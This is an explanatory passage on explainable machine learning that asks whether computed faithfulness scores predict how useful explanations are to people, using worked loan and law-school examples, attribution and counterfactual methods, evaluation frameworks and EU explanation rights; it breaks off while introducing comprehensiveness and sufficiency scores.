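# Do faithfulness scores predict whether explanations of machine-learning models are useful to people?

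## Explanations, faithfulness scores and usefulness

In machine learning, an explanation gives a person information about why a model produced a particular output. A model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into a prediction. Many accurate models combine so many learned numbers that nobody can follow the calculation by reading it, so researchers in interpretable (or explainable) machine learning have developed methods that generate explanations for existing models. They usually compare these methods by faithfulness scores, which estimate how closely an explanation reflects what the model relies on. A computer calculates these scores without any people taking part.

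Developers use explanations to find bugs, auditors to check whether a model is biased, and rejected loan applicants to learn how to get approved. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) described a persistent gap between these uses and the technical objectives that researchers optimise, such as faithfulness. They argued that researchers should test each method on a concrete use before recommending it.

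### A rejected loan application

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of annual income, takes away 3 for every £1,000 of existing debt and adds 4 for every year of credit history. The lender approves anyone with at least 72 points. One applicant has an income of £30,000, debts of £10,000 and three years of credit history. That makes 60 − 30 + 12 = 42 points, so the lender rejects them. The average applicant has an income of £40,000, debts of £6,000 and nine years of credit history, which makes 98 points.

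One way to explain the rejection is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. For a model that adds up weighted features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a formula that can be worked out by hand. It assumes that the features vary independently, and multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

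- Income: 2 × (30 − 40) = −20
- Debt: −3 × (10 − 6) = −12
- Credit history: 4 × (3 − 9) = −24

The three numbers sum to −56, which is exactly the difference between this applicant and the average one. Credit history ranks as the most important reason and debt as the least.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan at £45,000. The same statement is true here, because another £15,000 of income brings the missing 30 points. Clearing the whole £10,000 of debt would also bring 30 points, and so would seven and a half more years of credit history. Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest change as the ideal, but there is no obvious way to compare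 a pound of income with a year of waiting. They accept that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one.

### The attribution methods that recur

A model this simple needs no separate explanation, since anyone can read the weights. Explanations of a deep neural network have to be approximate, and seven methods for producing them appear often in the research. The first four use gradients, the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes very slightly. The other three change or withhold parts of the input and measure the effect on the output.

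- Gradient saliency: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel of an image by the size of its gradient, so that the brightest pixels are those where the smallest change would move the output most.
- Integrated Gradients: Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, added up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input.
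- SmoothGrad: Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averaged the saliency maps of many copies of one image, each with different random noise.
- Grad-CAM: *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a coarse heatmap of important regions, which comes from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer (roughly, the last stage that still keeps track of where things are in the picture).
- Occlusion: cover part of the image and see how the output changes, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).
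- LIME: Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made many copies of an input with words or image patches missing, fitted a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on those copies, with the closest copies counting most, and presented the weights as the explanation.
- SHAP: Lundberg and Lee averaged the change in the expected output when a feature's value becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. The loan calculation above is the special case for a weighted sum.

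These methods can disagree about the same decision. Suppose the lender stopped awarding points for income above £50,000. For an applicant on £60,000, the gradient for income would be zero, because a little more or less income would not change the points awarded, so plain saliency would give income no importance. Integrated Gradients, starting from an income of zero, would credit income with 100 points. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients around a case like this. Faithfulness scores are the usual way to judge which of the two maps is better.

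### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Usefulness, a third property, is the measured improvement in a person's performance on a specified task when they have the explanation, compared with a stated baseline such as performance without it. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

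An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a text generator trained on explanations written by people, which produces fluent reasons whether or not they have anything to do with the model being explained. If a lender used one to explain its loan model's decisions, it could send an applicant a letter blaming low income when the real cause was their postcode. The applicant would find the letter convincing, get a better-paid job and be rejected again.

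In a model with thousands of features, a complete list of each feature's contribution is faithful because every number is correct, but Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction from such a list. Saliency maps raise a similar difficulty. They often look like scattered specks, and Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the specks might faithfully show what the network is doing.

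Jacovi and Goldberg constructed a case in which explanations are useful without being convincing or reflecting the model's reasoning. A hypothetical system highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlighted punctuation is a reliable warning, and a user who heeds it will accept fewer wrong answers.

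From this they concluded that good performance by users is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. They also ruled out asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their argument is a good reason to measure faithfulness without involving people. It also means that a faithfulness score contains no information about people, so separate experiments have to test whether it is linked to usefulness.

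Plausibility is no substitute, because an implausible explanation is sometimes the more useful one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME then showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. People could tell that the classifier had learned the quirks of the dataset because these words are an absurd basis for recognising atheism.

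### Three uses, and what counts as success

An explanation that helps one person may be worthless to another, so any claim of usefulness must specify the person and the task. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage.

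| Use | Who acts | What counts as success | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | A developer, who can change the model or its training data | The developer identifies the actual fault, or repairs it | The developer notices that the model treats a blank debt field as no debt |
| Discovering a bias | An auditor, or a person whom the decisions affect | That person judges correctly whether the model disadvantages a group | The auditor notices that postcodes act as a stand-in for ethnicity |
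| Changing a decision, or recourse | The rejected applicant | The applicant acts and then obtains a different decision | The applicant pays off a debt, reapplies and gets the loan |

The word "correctly" matters in the second row because an auditor who calls every model biased will catch all the biased ones. A fair test therefore has to include unbiased models too. In the first row, "debugging" is too vague a task to evaluate an explanation on, so it needs to be narrowed to a question with a right answer. Chen and colleagues describe a data scientist who suspects that an image model detects tennis rackets by looking for the person holding them. A test could ask people to decide whether the model relies on the person or the racket.

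In one experiment that measured usefulness, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in front of snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with explanations from LIME. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The gain is large, but some of it may have come from seeing the same pictures a second time. The experiment included only one explanation method, so it could not test whether a more faithful explanation would have helped more.

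### Why faithfulness might predict usefulness, and why it might not

We would expect more faithful explanations to be more useful, because people who rely on a false explanation of a model act on the wrong thing. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe a developer who tries to correct a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature but corrects something else after being misled about which feature it is. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

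American credit law rests on similar reasoning. A creditor who turns down an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the law is partly meant to deter discrimination. If lenders didn't have to give their actual reasons, they could hide a forbidden reason behind an innocuous one. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

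*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) links faithfulness and usefulness more closely by treating an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people predict what the model will do with similar inputs. How well people can make such predictions is known as simulatability. Explanations that are faithful by this definition are useful for prediction, but not necessarily for other purposes. For example, being able to predict another rejection doesn't by itself help an applicant get a loan.

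A faithful explanation may still be hard to understand. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, found that participants described highlighted words as opaque and seemingly arbitrary, and narrative explanations as structured and coherent. These are impressions, so they are evidence about plausibility more than about performance. The difference matters because people are easily satisfied. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people were content with empty information as long as it had the form of an explanation. Careful studies therefore include a placebo explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the model.

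An explanation may also be true without telling people what they need to know. One common way to score an attribution is to reset the top-ranked feature and measure how much the model's output changes. For the loan applicant, resetting credit history to the average changes the output by 24 points, while resetting debt changes it by only 12, so an explanation that ranks credit history first gets the better faithfulness score. But if the applicant has £10,000 in savings, they could clear the debt and qualify at once, and the explanation with the better score ranks debt last. The attribution measures distance from the average applicant, so it doesn't show this person how to reach 72.

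Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing rejected applicants with someone close to the approval line, which would help but would not remove the problem when features interact. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, and either one alone adds nothing. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values, the game-theoretic averages behind SHAP, splits the 4 equally, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the pair would remove the full 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the figure for credit use was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would lower the score does not work in every case. When either of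 two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one achieves nothing, so both would drop off the list.

*XALIGN* (2026) takes the middle position that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation people can act on. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-mark example suggests that faithfulness is not necessary when the user only has to accept or reject an answer, because any reliable warning is enough. Faithfulness is more plausibly necessary for the three uses in the table, where the person has to get something right about the model itself.

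A score may also be a poor measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can independently observe the faithfulness of a language model's written reasoning, so researchers can check a score only against other scores. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A particular score could therefore fail to predict usefulness even if faithfulness matters a great deal to users.

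It takes an experiment to settle whether explanations with higher faithfulness scores help people more. Researchers would compute a faithfulness score for each of several explanations of the same model's decisions. They would then randomly assign people who have one of the three tasks to receive one of these explanations, a placebo or no explanation. Finally, they would compare how the explanations rank by score with how they rank by people's results on the task.

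## What Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Wachter and colleagues, asked of explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* for researchers who develop and compare explanation methods. Wachter and colleagues (2017) wrote about people affected by automated decisions, such as rejected loan applicants. Both papers propose what explanations should achieve and for whom, but neither reports an experiment with people, so they are not evidence that any method achieves it.

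### When a decision needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something, or present it in understandable terms, to a human. They complained that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers declared one type of model, such as a short list of rules, interpretable and then worked on its accuracy. That left no way to tell whether a model that uses only a few features is more interpretable than one that matches each case to a few typical examples.

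Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think that every system needs an explanation. They considered explanations unnecessary when mistakes do little harm, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in practice enough to trust it. Sorting letters by postal code is one example.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that an explanation becomes necessary when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. They called this incompleteness and distinguished it from uncertainty. A tracking system's estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it. A lender that wants a fair loan model, however, can't list every form unfairness might take.

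Incompleteness also arises outside fairness. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Scientists want knowledge, which no formula defines. Developers may optimize a medical system to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Goals such as privacy and accurate prediction can also conflict, and people have to settle the trade-off case by case.

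When people can't measure a quality directly, they can still look at an explanation and see whether something is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim named seven qualities that explanations could help them check:

- Fairness: the model does not discriminate against protected groups.
- Privacy: the model protects sensitive information in the data.
- Reliability and robustness: the model still performs well when its inputs or settings vary.
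- Causality: if the model predicts that a change will have some effect, the effect also occurs in the real world.
- Usability: the model gives people information that helps them do a task.
- Trust: people have confidence in the model.

On this view, people use an explanation to check something else, which is a reason to want it to be faithful. But Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed measuring whether people with the explanation found more errors, learned new facts or reduced discrimination, not whether the explanation was faithful.

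### Three levels of evaluation

The most direct way to measure this is application-grounded evaluation, in which people do the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should have doctors use it to diagnose patients. If that takes too long, the doctors can do a shorter or partial version. An important baseline is how well people do with explanations written by other people.

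Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one. Members of the public can take part, so it costs less and more people can join. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave three examples:

- Forced choice: people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- Forward simulation: people see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output.
- Counterfactual simulation: people see an explanation, an input and an output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

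Forced choice records people's opinions of an explanation, so it tests plausibility. Forward simulation measures simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Counterfactual simulation is closest to the rejected applicant's problem, although someone who gives the right answer in an experiment may still be unable to make that change in real life.

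Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers choose a formal property, such as sparsity (using few features), as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and a computer measures it. Faithfulness scores also belong at this level.

Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally-grounded evaluation, which relies on proxies, most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or the property being measured. A researcher who shows that a new method gives sparser explanations is assuming that someone has already shown sparser explanations to be better for people.

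Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is wide, because researchers can call almost any new method immature. It is narrowed by a separate rule that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim only to optimise a proxy better can evaluate their method on the proxy alone, but those who claim to help doctors need an experiment with doctors or on a closely related task.

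### Which proxy suits which task

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which proxies are best for which applications, but they suggested finding out with a large table that has a row for every real task and a column for every explanation method. Each cell would record how well people did that task with that method. For example, one cell might record how much a small decision tree helped American doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

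With enough cells filled in, an algorithm could look for a few hidden factors behind the results, much as film recommendation systems infer people's tastes from their ratings. These factors could then help predict which methods would suit a new task.

Filling in the cells is difficult because each one requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of realistic problems, ideally with experts who have agreed to work through them. One collection might contain loan-discrimination cases in which a system has to help a lawyer reach a decision.

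A faithfulness score that depends only on the model and the explanation ranks the methods in the same order for every task in the matrix. Suppose attributions help a lender's developers more than counterfactuals do, while counterfactuals help rejected applicants more. A score that ranks the two methods correctly for developers will then rank them in the wrong order for applicants. Researchers may therefore have to validate a score separately for each kind of task.

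Doshi-Velez and Kim also guessed at what the hidden factors might be. They thought that four features of a task might matter:

- Scope: whether the person wants to know about the model's general patterns or about one decision.
- The gap in the specification: which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly. Someone may be idly curious about self-driving cars, or may want to check which sensor readings would make a car leave the road by 10 centimetres.
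- Time: a nurse at a bedside may have seconds, while a scientist may have days.
- Expertise: specialists may prefer a larger explanation that confirms facts they already know.

For explanations, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested looking at the basic units a person has to take in, which they called cognitive chunks. A chunk might be a single feature, a group of features with a familiar name such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. The number of chunks might matter, and so might how they are arranged into rules or hierarchies, how they combine, and whether people can understand any statement of uncertainty.

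In the loan case, an auditor may spend days studying a model's general patterns, while an applicant wants to understand one letter in a few minutes. The applicant has to interpret three numbers if the explanation is an attribution, but only has to read one sentence if it is a counterfactual.

Neither list includes faithfulness, but Doshi-Velez and Kim said that the lists were incomplete, so its absence is not evidence against it. The listed factors could easily distort a comparison between faithful and unfaithful explanations. If a faithful explanation has three chunks and an unfaithful one has thirty, an experiment that compares them can't separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of brevity.

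### Explanations that help a person act

Wachter and colleagues started from the position of the person affected and gave explanations three aims:

- Understand: the person learns why the system made this decision.
- Contest: the person gets grounds for challenging the decision, such as an error in their data.
- Alter: the person learns what to change to get a better decision in future.

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different result in future. A counterfactual explanation describes how some variables would have to change for the model's output to change, with all other variables held constant. It is a statement about the model, so it can be true even if the model is wrong about the world. If a lender's model favoured applicants born in January, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in January"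 could be true even if birth month had no bearing on repayment.

To find such statements, Wachter and colleagues turned the usual training procedure around. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data x′, and y′ is the output the person wants, which is 72 points in the loan example. The squared term penalises missing that target. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and the altered data, so it penalises large changes. The number λ sets how much hitting the target matters, and the computer keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′. Starting the search from several random points can produce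 different counterfactuals to offer the person.

To calculate the distance, the method divides the size of the change in each feature, whether up or down, by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), then adds up the results. The MAD measures how much a feature typically varies. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000. The median is £40,000, and the incomes differ from it by £20,000, £10,000, £0, £10,000 and £20,000. The MAD is the median of those differences, £10,000. It would stay the same if the best-paid applicant earned £600,000 instead.

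Suppose also that the MAD is £4,000 for debt and three years for credit history. The rejected applicant from the earlier example needs 30 more points, and each of these changes would provide them:

| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 more income | 15 ÷ 10 | 1.5 |
| £10,000 less debt | 10 ÷ 4 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 more years of credit history | 7.5 ÷ 3 | 2.5 |
| £7,500 more income and £5,000 less debt | 7.5 ÷ 10 + 5 ÷ 4 | 2.0 |

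The method would choose the rise in income. Adding up the changes in this way tends to favour answers that alter only a few features and are therefore easier to explain. If the method squared each term before adding, the best answer would combine about £8,700 more income, £2,100 less debt and 19 more months of credit history.

Dividing by the MAD lets us compare pounds with years, based on how much each feature varies among applicants. It doesn't account for how hard a change would be for this person, so the method would choose the pay rise even for an applicant with enough savings to clear the debt. Wachter and colleagues described their distance as a sensible first choice that others should refine for each subject and task. Only recourse studies can show whether a short distance means a change that people will accept and manage to make.

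The method also treats the features as independent. Wachter and colleagues defended this partly because counterfactuals can direct people to errors in their data, and an error in one field needn't come with an error in another. They also thought lenders would find it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. But the assumption can be a problem for someone trying to change a decision. They acknowledged that raising one's income by changing career may affect other variables too.

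### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a dataset of American law students. They trained a small neural network to predict each student's first-year average grade from their earlier grade average, their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. A prediction of 0 meant an average student. They chose this dataset because models trained on it are known to be biased against Black people.

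For five students they asked what would have to be different for the network to predict exactly 0. Their first attempt, which did not adjust for how much each feature varies, gave some absurd answers. Race was a number in the data, 0 for white and 1 for Black, and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They solved this by fixing race at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, then keeping whichever answer was closer to the real student. One student's grade average still came out at 8.4 and another's at −1.6. When they weighted the distance by MAD, the grade averages stayed as they were and they got these results:

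| Student | Race | Earlier grades | LSAT | Prediction | What would give a prediction of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | LSAT of 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | LSAT of 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | LSAT of 33.5, and white |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | LSAT of 35.8, and white |
| 5 | White | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | LSAT of 34.9 |

The counterfactuals for both Black students include a change of race, which shows that the network's predictions depend on race. The predictions for students 3 and 5 also suggest this, because the network predicted a worse result for student 3, who had better grades and a better LSAT score.

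How useful student 3's explanation is depends on what it is used for. It gives the student grounds to contest a decision based on the prediction, although Wachter and colleagues noted that the influence of race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. It is useless as advice on changing the decision, because the student can't become white and the explanation doesn't include the LSAT score a Black student would need. To find that score, someone would have to run the search again with race fixed.

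### What a counterfactual can't show about bias

None of the white students' counterfactuals mentions race. Student 5, reading only their own explanation, would have no reason to suspect that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

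They also expected large-scale statistics to be better than explanations of individual decisions at uncovering systematic bias. An auditor with thousands of decisions can compare the lender's approval rates for applicants who have similar finances but belong to different groups. Wachter and colleagues doubted that explanations of individual decisions would help enforce fairness at all. They cited research by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made algorithms less accurate and slightly more racist.

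An auditor usually needs to know people's ethnicity to calculate such statistics, and European law treats ethnicity as sensitive data. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave more of the organisations that develop or use AI systems a legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

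### Must an explanation reveal how the model works?

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that a system could explain its reasoning so that people could verify that it was sound, whereas Wachter and colleagues held that a person can understand, contest or alter a decision without learning anything about the model's internal logic. Even their small law-school network had 941 weights, and the largest networks of the time had more than ten million parameters. They doubted that anyone could make the logic of such a model meaningful to the public.

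Wachter and colleagues were also sceptical of methods such as LIME, which approximate a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. They gave the example of a person who wants a score of −10 or lower, where the score follows a curve that depends on one variable. A straight line that matched the curve exactly at the person's current position predicted that a value of −2.5 would produce a score of −10, but the true score at that value was 91.5. The line was faithful to the model near the person's position but misleading about how to reach the score they wanted. A counterfactual gave a value that worked, 2.15.

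The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted their simplified tests to apply equally to a model people can read directly and to an explanation produced afterwards for a model they can't. A counterfactual could pass those tests without revealing any internal logic. Wachter and colleagues accepted that research on other kinds of explanation should continue, and that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to know how a system functions. A developer repairing a model usually needs to know this, while a loan applicant usually doesn't.

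They differ more sharply over fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected explanations to help people notice discrimination that no formal definition had anticipated, whereas Wachter and colleagues expected statistics to be better at revealing discrimination. An experiment could settle this by giving some auditors explanations and others statistics.

Anyone with access to the model can check whether a counterfactual is faithful by entering the altered data and seeing whether the decision changes. All the counterfactuals in the loan example pass this check, so it can't rank them, even though some would help the applicant far more than others. Wachter and colleagues ranked them by distance instead. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, distance was a proxy that still needed to be tested with people.

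### The right to an explanation in European law

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in its preamble. Its binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues took this to mean a general overview of the system.

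The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a different conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

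The Court ruled in February 2025 that when a decision is based solely on automated processing, the GDPR gives the person affected "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it reached. The main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, so they have to be able to understand the reasons for it and which of their data the system used.

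The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which amounts to requiring faithfulness. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, even if it is accurate.

The Court of Justice rejected Wachter and colleagues' reading of the law but allowed explanations close to the counterfactuals they proposed. It said that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It did not require companies to advise people on how to get a better decision next time. A company cannot simply refuse to explain because of trade secrets. It has to submit the information it considers protected to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

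Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right, to an explanation from the organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision about them. It applies to most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 also covers cases in which a human makes the final decision, which the GDPR right may not cover. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to the Act's preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

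It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the listed high-risk systems. Since the right depends on a system being high-risk, a rejected applicant may be unable to rely on it before then, though the GDPR right is already in force.

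### Turning the requirements into tests

Each requirement in the two papers can become an experiment once it has a person, a task, an outcome and a baseline. These are possible versions for a lender's model:

| Requirement | Person | Task | Outcome measured | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Auditor | Decide which of several models disadvantage an ethnic group | Correct verdicts on biased and unbiased models | Approval statistics for each group |
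| Privacy | Data-protection officer | Decide which models reveal facts about people in the training data | Correct verdicts on leaky and safe models | The models' outputs alone |
| Reliability | Developer | Predict which new applicants the model will misjudge | Correct predictions | The model's own confidence in each decision |
| Robustness | Developer | Predict which small changes to an application will flip the decision | Correct predictions, which the model itself can confirm | A set of past decisions |
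| Causality | Credit analyst | Predict whether reducing people's debts would make them repay more often | Agreement with the result of a randomised trial | The analyst's prediction without an explanation |
| Usability | Loan officer | Decide on old applications whose outcome the researchers know | Accuracy and time taken | The model's prediction without an explanation |
| Trust | Loan officer | Accept or overrule each of the model's predictions | How often the officer accepts right predictions and overrules wrong ones | The model's prediction without an explanation |
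| Understanding a decision | Rejected applicant | Predict the decision on altered versions of their application | Correct predictions | A rejection letter without reasons |
| Contesting a decision | Rejected applicant whose file may contain an error | Find the error that led to the rejection | Errors found, and complaints about correct data | A full copy of the file |
| Altering a decision | Rejected applicant | Choose a change, make it and reapply | Approval within a year, and the cost of the change | General advice on improving credit |

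Doshi-Velez and Kim define a trusted system as one that people have confidence in. The test for trust departs from this definition by counting both kinds of mistake. If researchers measured only confidence, a placebo explanation could pass by reassuring loan officers about wrong predictions.

The baseline for fairness is high because of Wachter and colleagues' claim about statistics. Explanations might help auditors who have no other evidence and add little for those who already have the approval rates. The baseline for contesting a decision is a full copy of the file, because people can already request their data. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the file might contain tens of thousands of items to check, so an explanation could help by showing which ones to look at.

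Altering a decision is the slowest requirement to test, since people may need months to pay off a debt or find a better-paid job. By then the lender may have changed its model, and an applicant who did what the explanation suggested could be turned down again. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the conditions in their counterfactual within a set period.

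## How faithfulness scores are computed and whether they agree

Computing a faithfulness score is much quicker than running experiments like these. A computer changes parts of the input and checks whether the model's output responds as the attribution implies. Shanklin and colleagues sorted eight common scores into three groups. The first group tests whether the output depends on the features the attribution ranks highest, the second tests whether those features are enough to produce the output, and the third tests whether the attribution's numbers match the changes in output. An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another.

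### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues popularised deletion and insertion curves in 2018, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). Calculating a deletion score for an image takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the attribution.
2. Replace the top 1% with a neutral value, such as grey, and record the model's output for the class it originally predicted.
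3. Repeat with the top 2%, the top 3% and so on, until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the outputs against the share of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

If the output falls early, the area is small, and researchers take the attribution to be more faithful. For insertion, the computer starts from an image made up entirely of the neutral value and restores the real pixels, most important first. A large area then counts as more faithful. If the outputs along the curve are f₀, f₁, …, fₙ, the area is:

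(1/n) × [(f₀ + f₁)/2 + (f₁ + f₂)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2]

The details vary from paper to paper. For example, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps and takes the average colour of the dataset as the neutral value for both scores.

### An example where the two scores disagree

Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay. The estimate starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.5 if the applicant has missed a loan payment (A), a card payment (B) or both, and by 0.4 if they have used most of their available credit (C). An applicant with all three problems has an estimated risk of 1.0. One attribution ranks the problems A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B.

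| Problems removed or restored | Deletion, A, B, C | Deletion, A, C, B | Insertion, A, B, C | Insertion, A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The order A, B, C does better on deletion, where lower is better. Removing A has no effect while B is still there, so the output falls further if the computer removes B next. The order A, C, B does better on insertion, where higher is better. When the computer restores the problems, B adds nothing once A is back, so the output rises faster if C is restored next.

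Suppose the lender rejects anyone whose risk is 0.55 or higher, and the applicant can fix only two problems. Fixing A and B lowers their risk to 0.5, which gets them the loan, while fixing A and C lowers it only to 0.6. So only the ranking with the better deletion score helps this applicant. The ranking with the better insertion score would suit someone who wants to know which problems are enough to produce the full risk of 1.0, since A and C do so without B.

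Deletion is not a dependable guide to reversing a decision either, as a third ranking shows:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion | Fixes needed to get below 0.55 | Fixes needed to get below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.68 | 0.58 | 2 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 3 | 1 |

The ranking C, A, B has the best deletion score because fixing C alone brings the risk down to 0.6. The risk then stays at 0.6 until the applicant has fixed both A and B. This ranking is therefore the best if the lender's limit is 0.7, but not if the limit is 0.55. The deletion score averages over the whole curve, but the applicant only needs to know where the curve crosses the lender's limit.

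### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, which is a set of words picked out as important. In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores for rationales, which Shanklin and colleagues give as follows. Here f(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the whole text:

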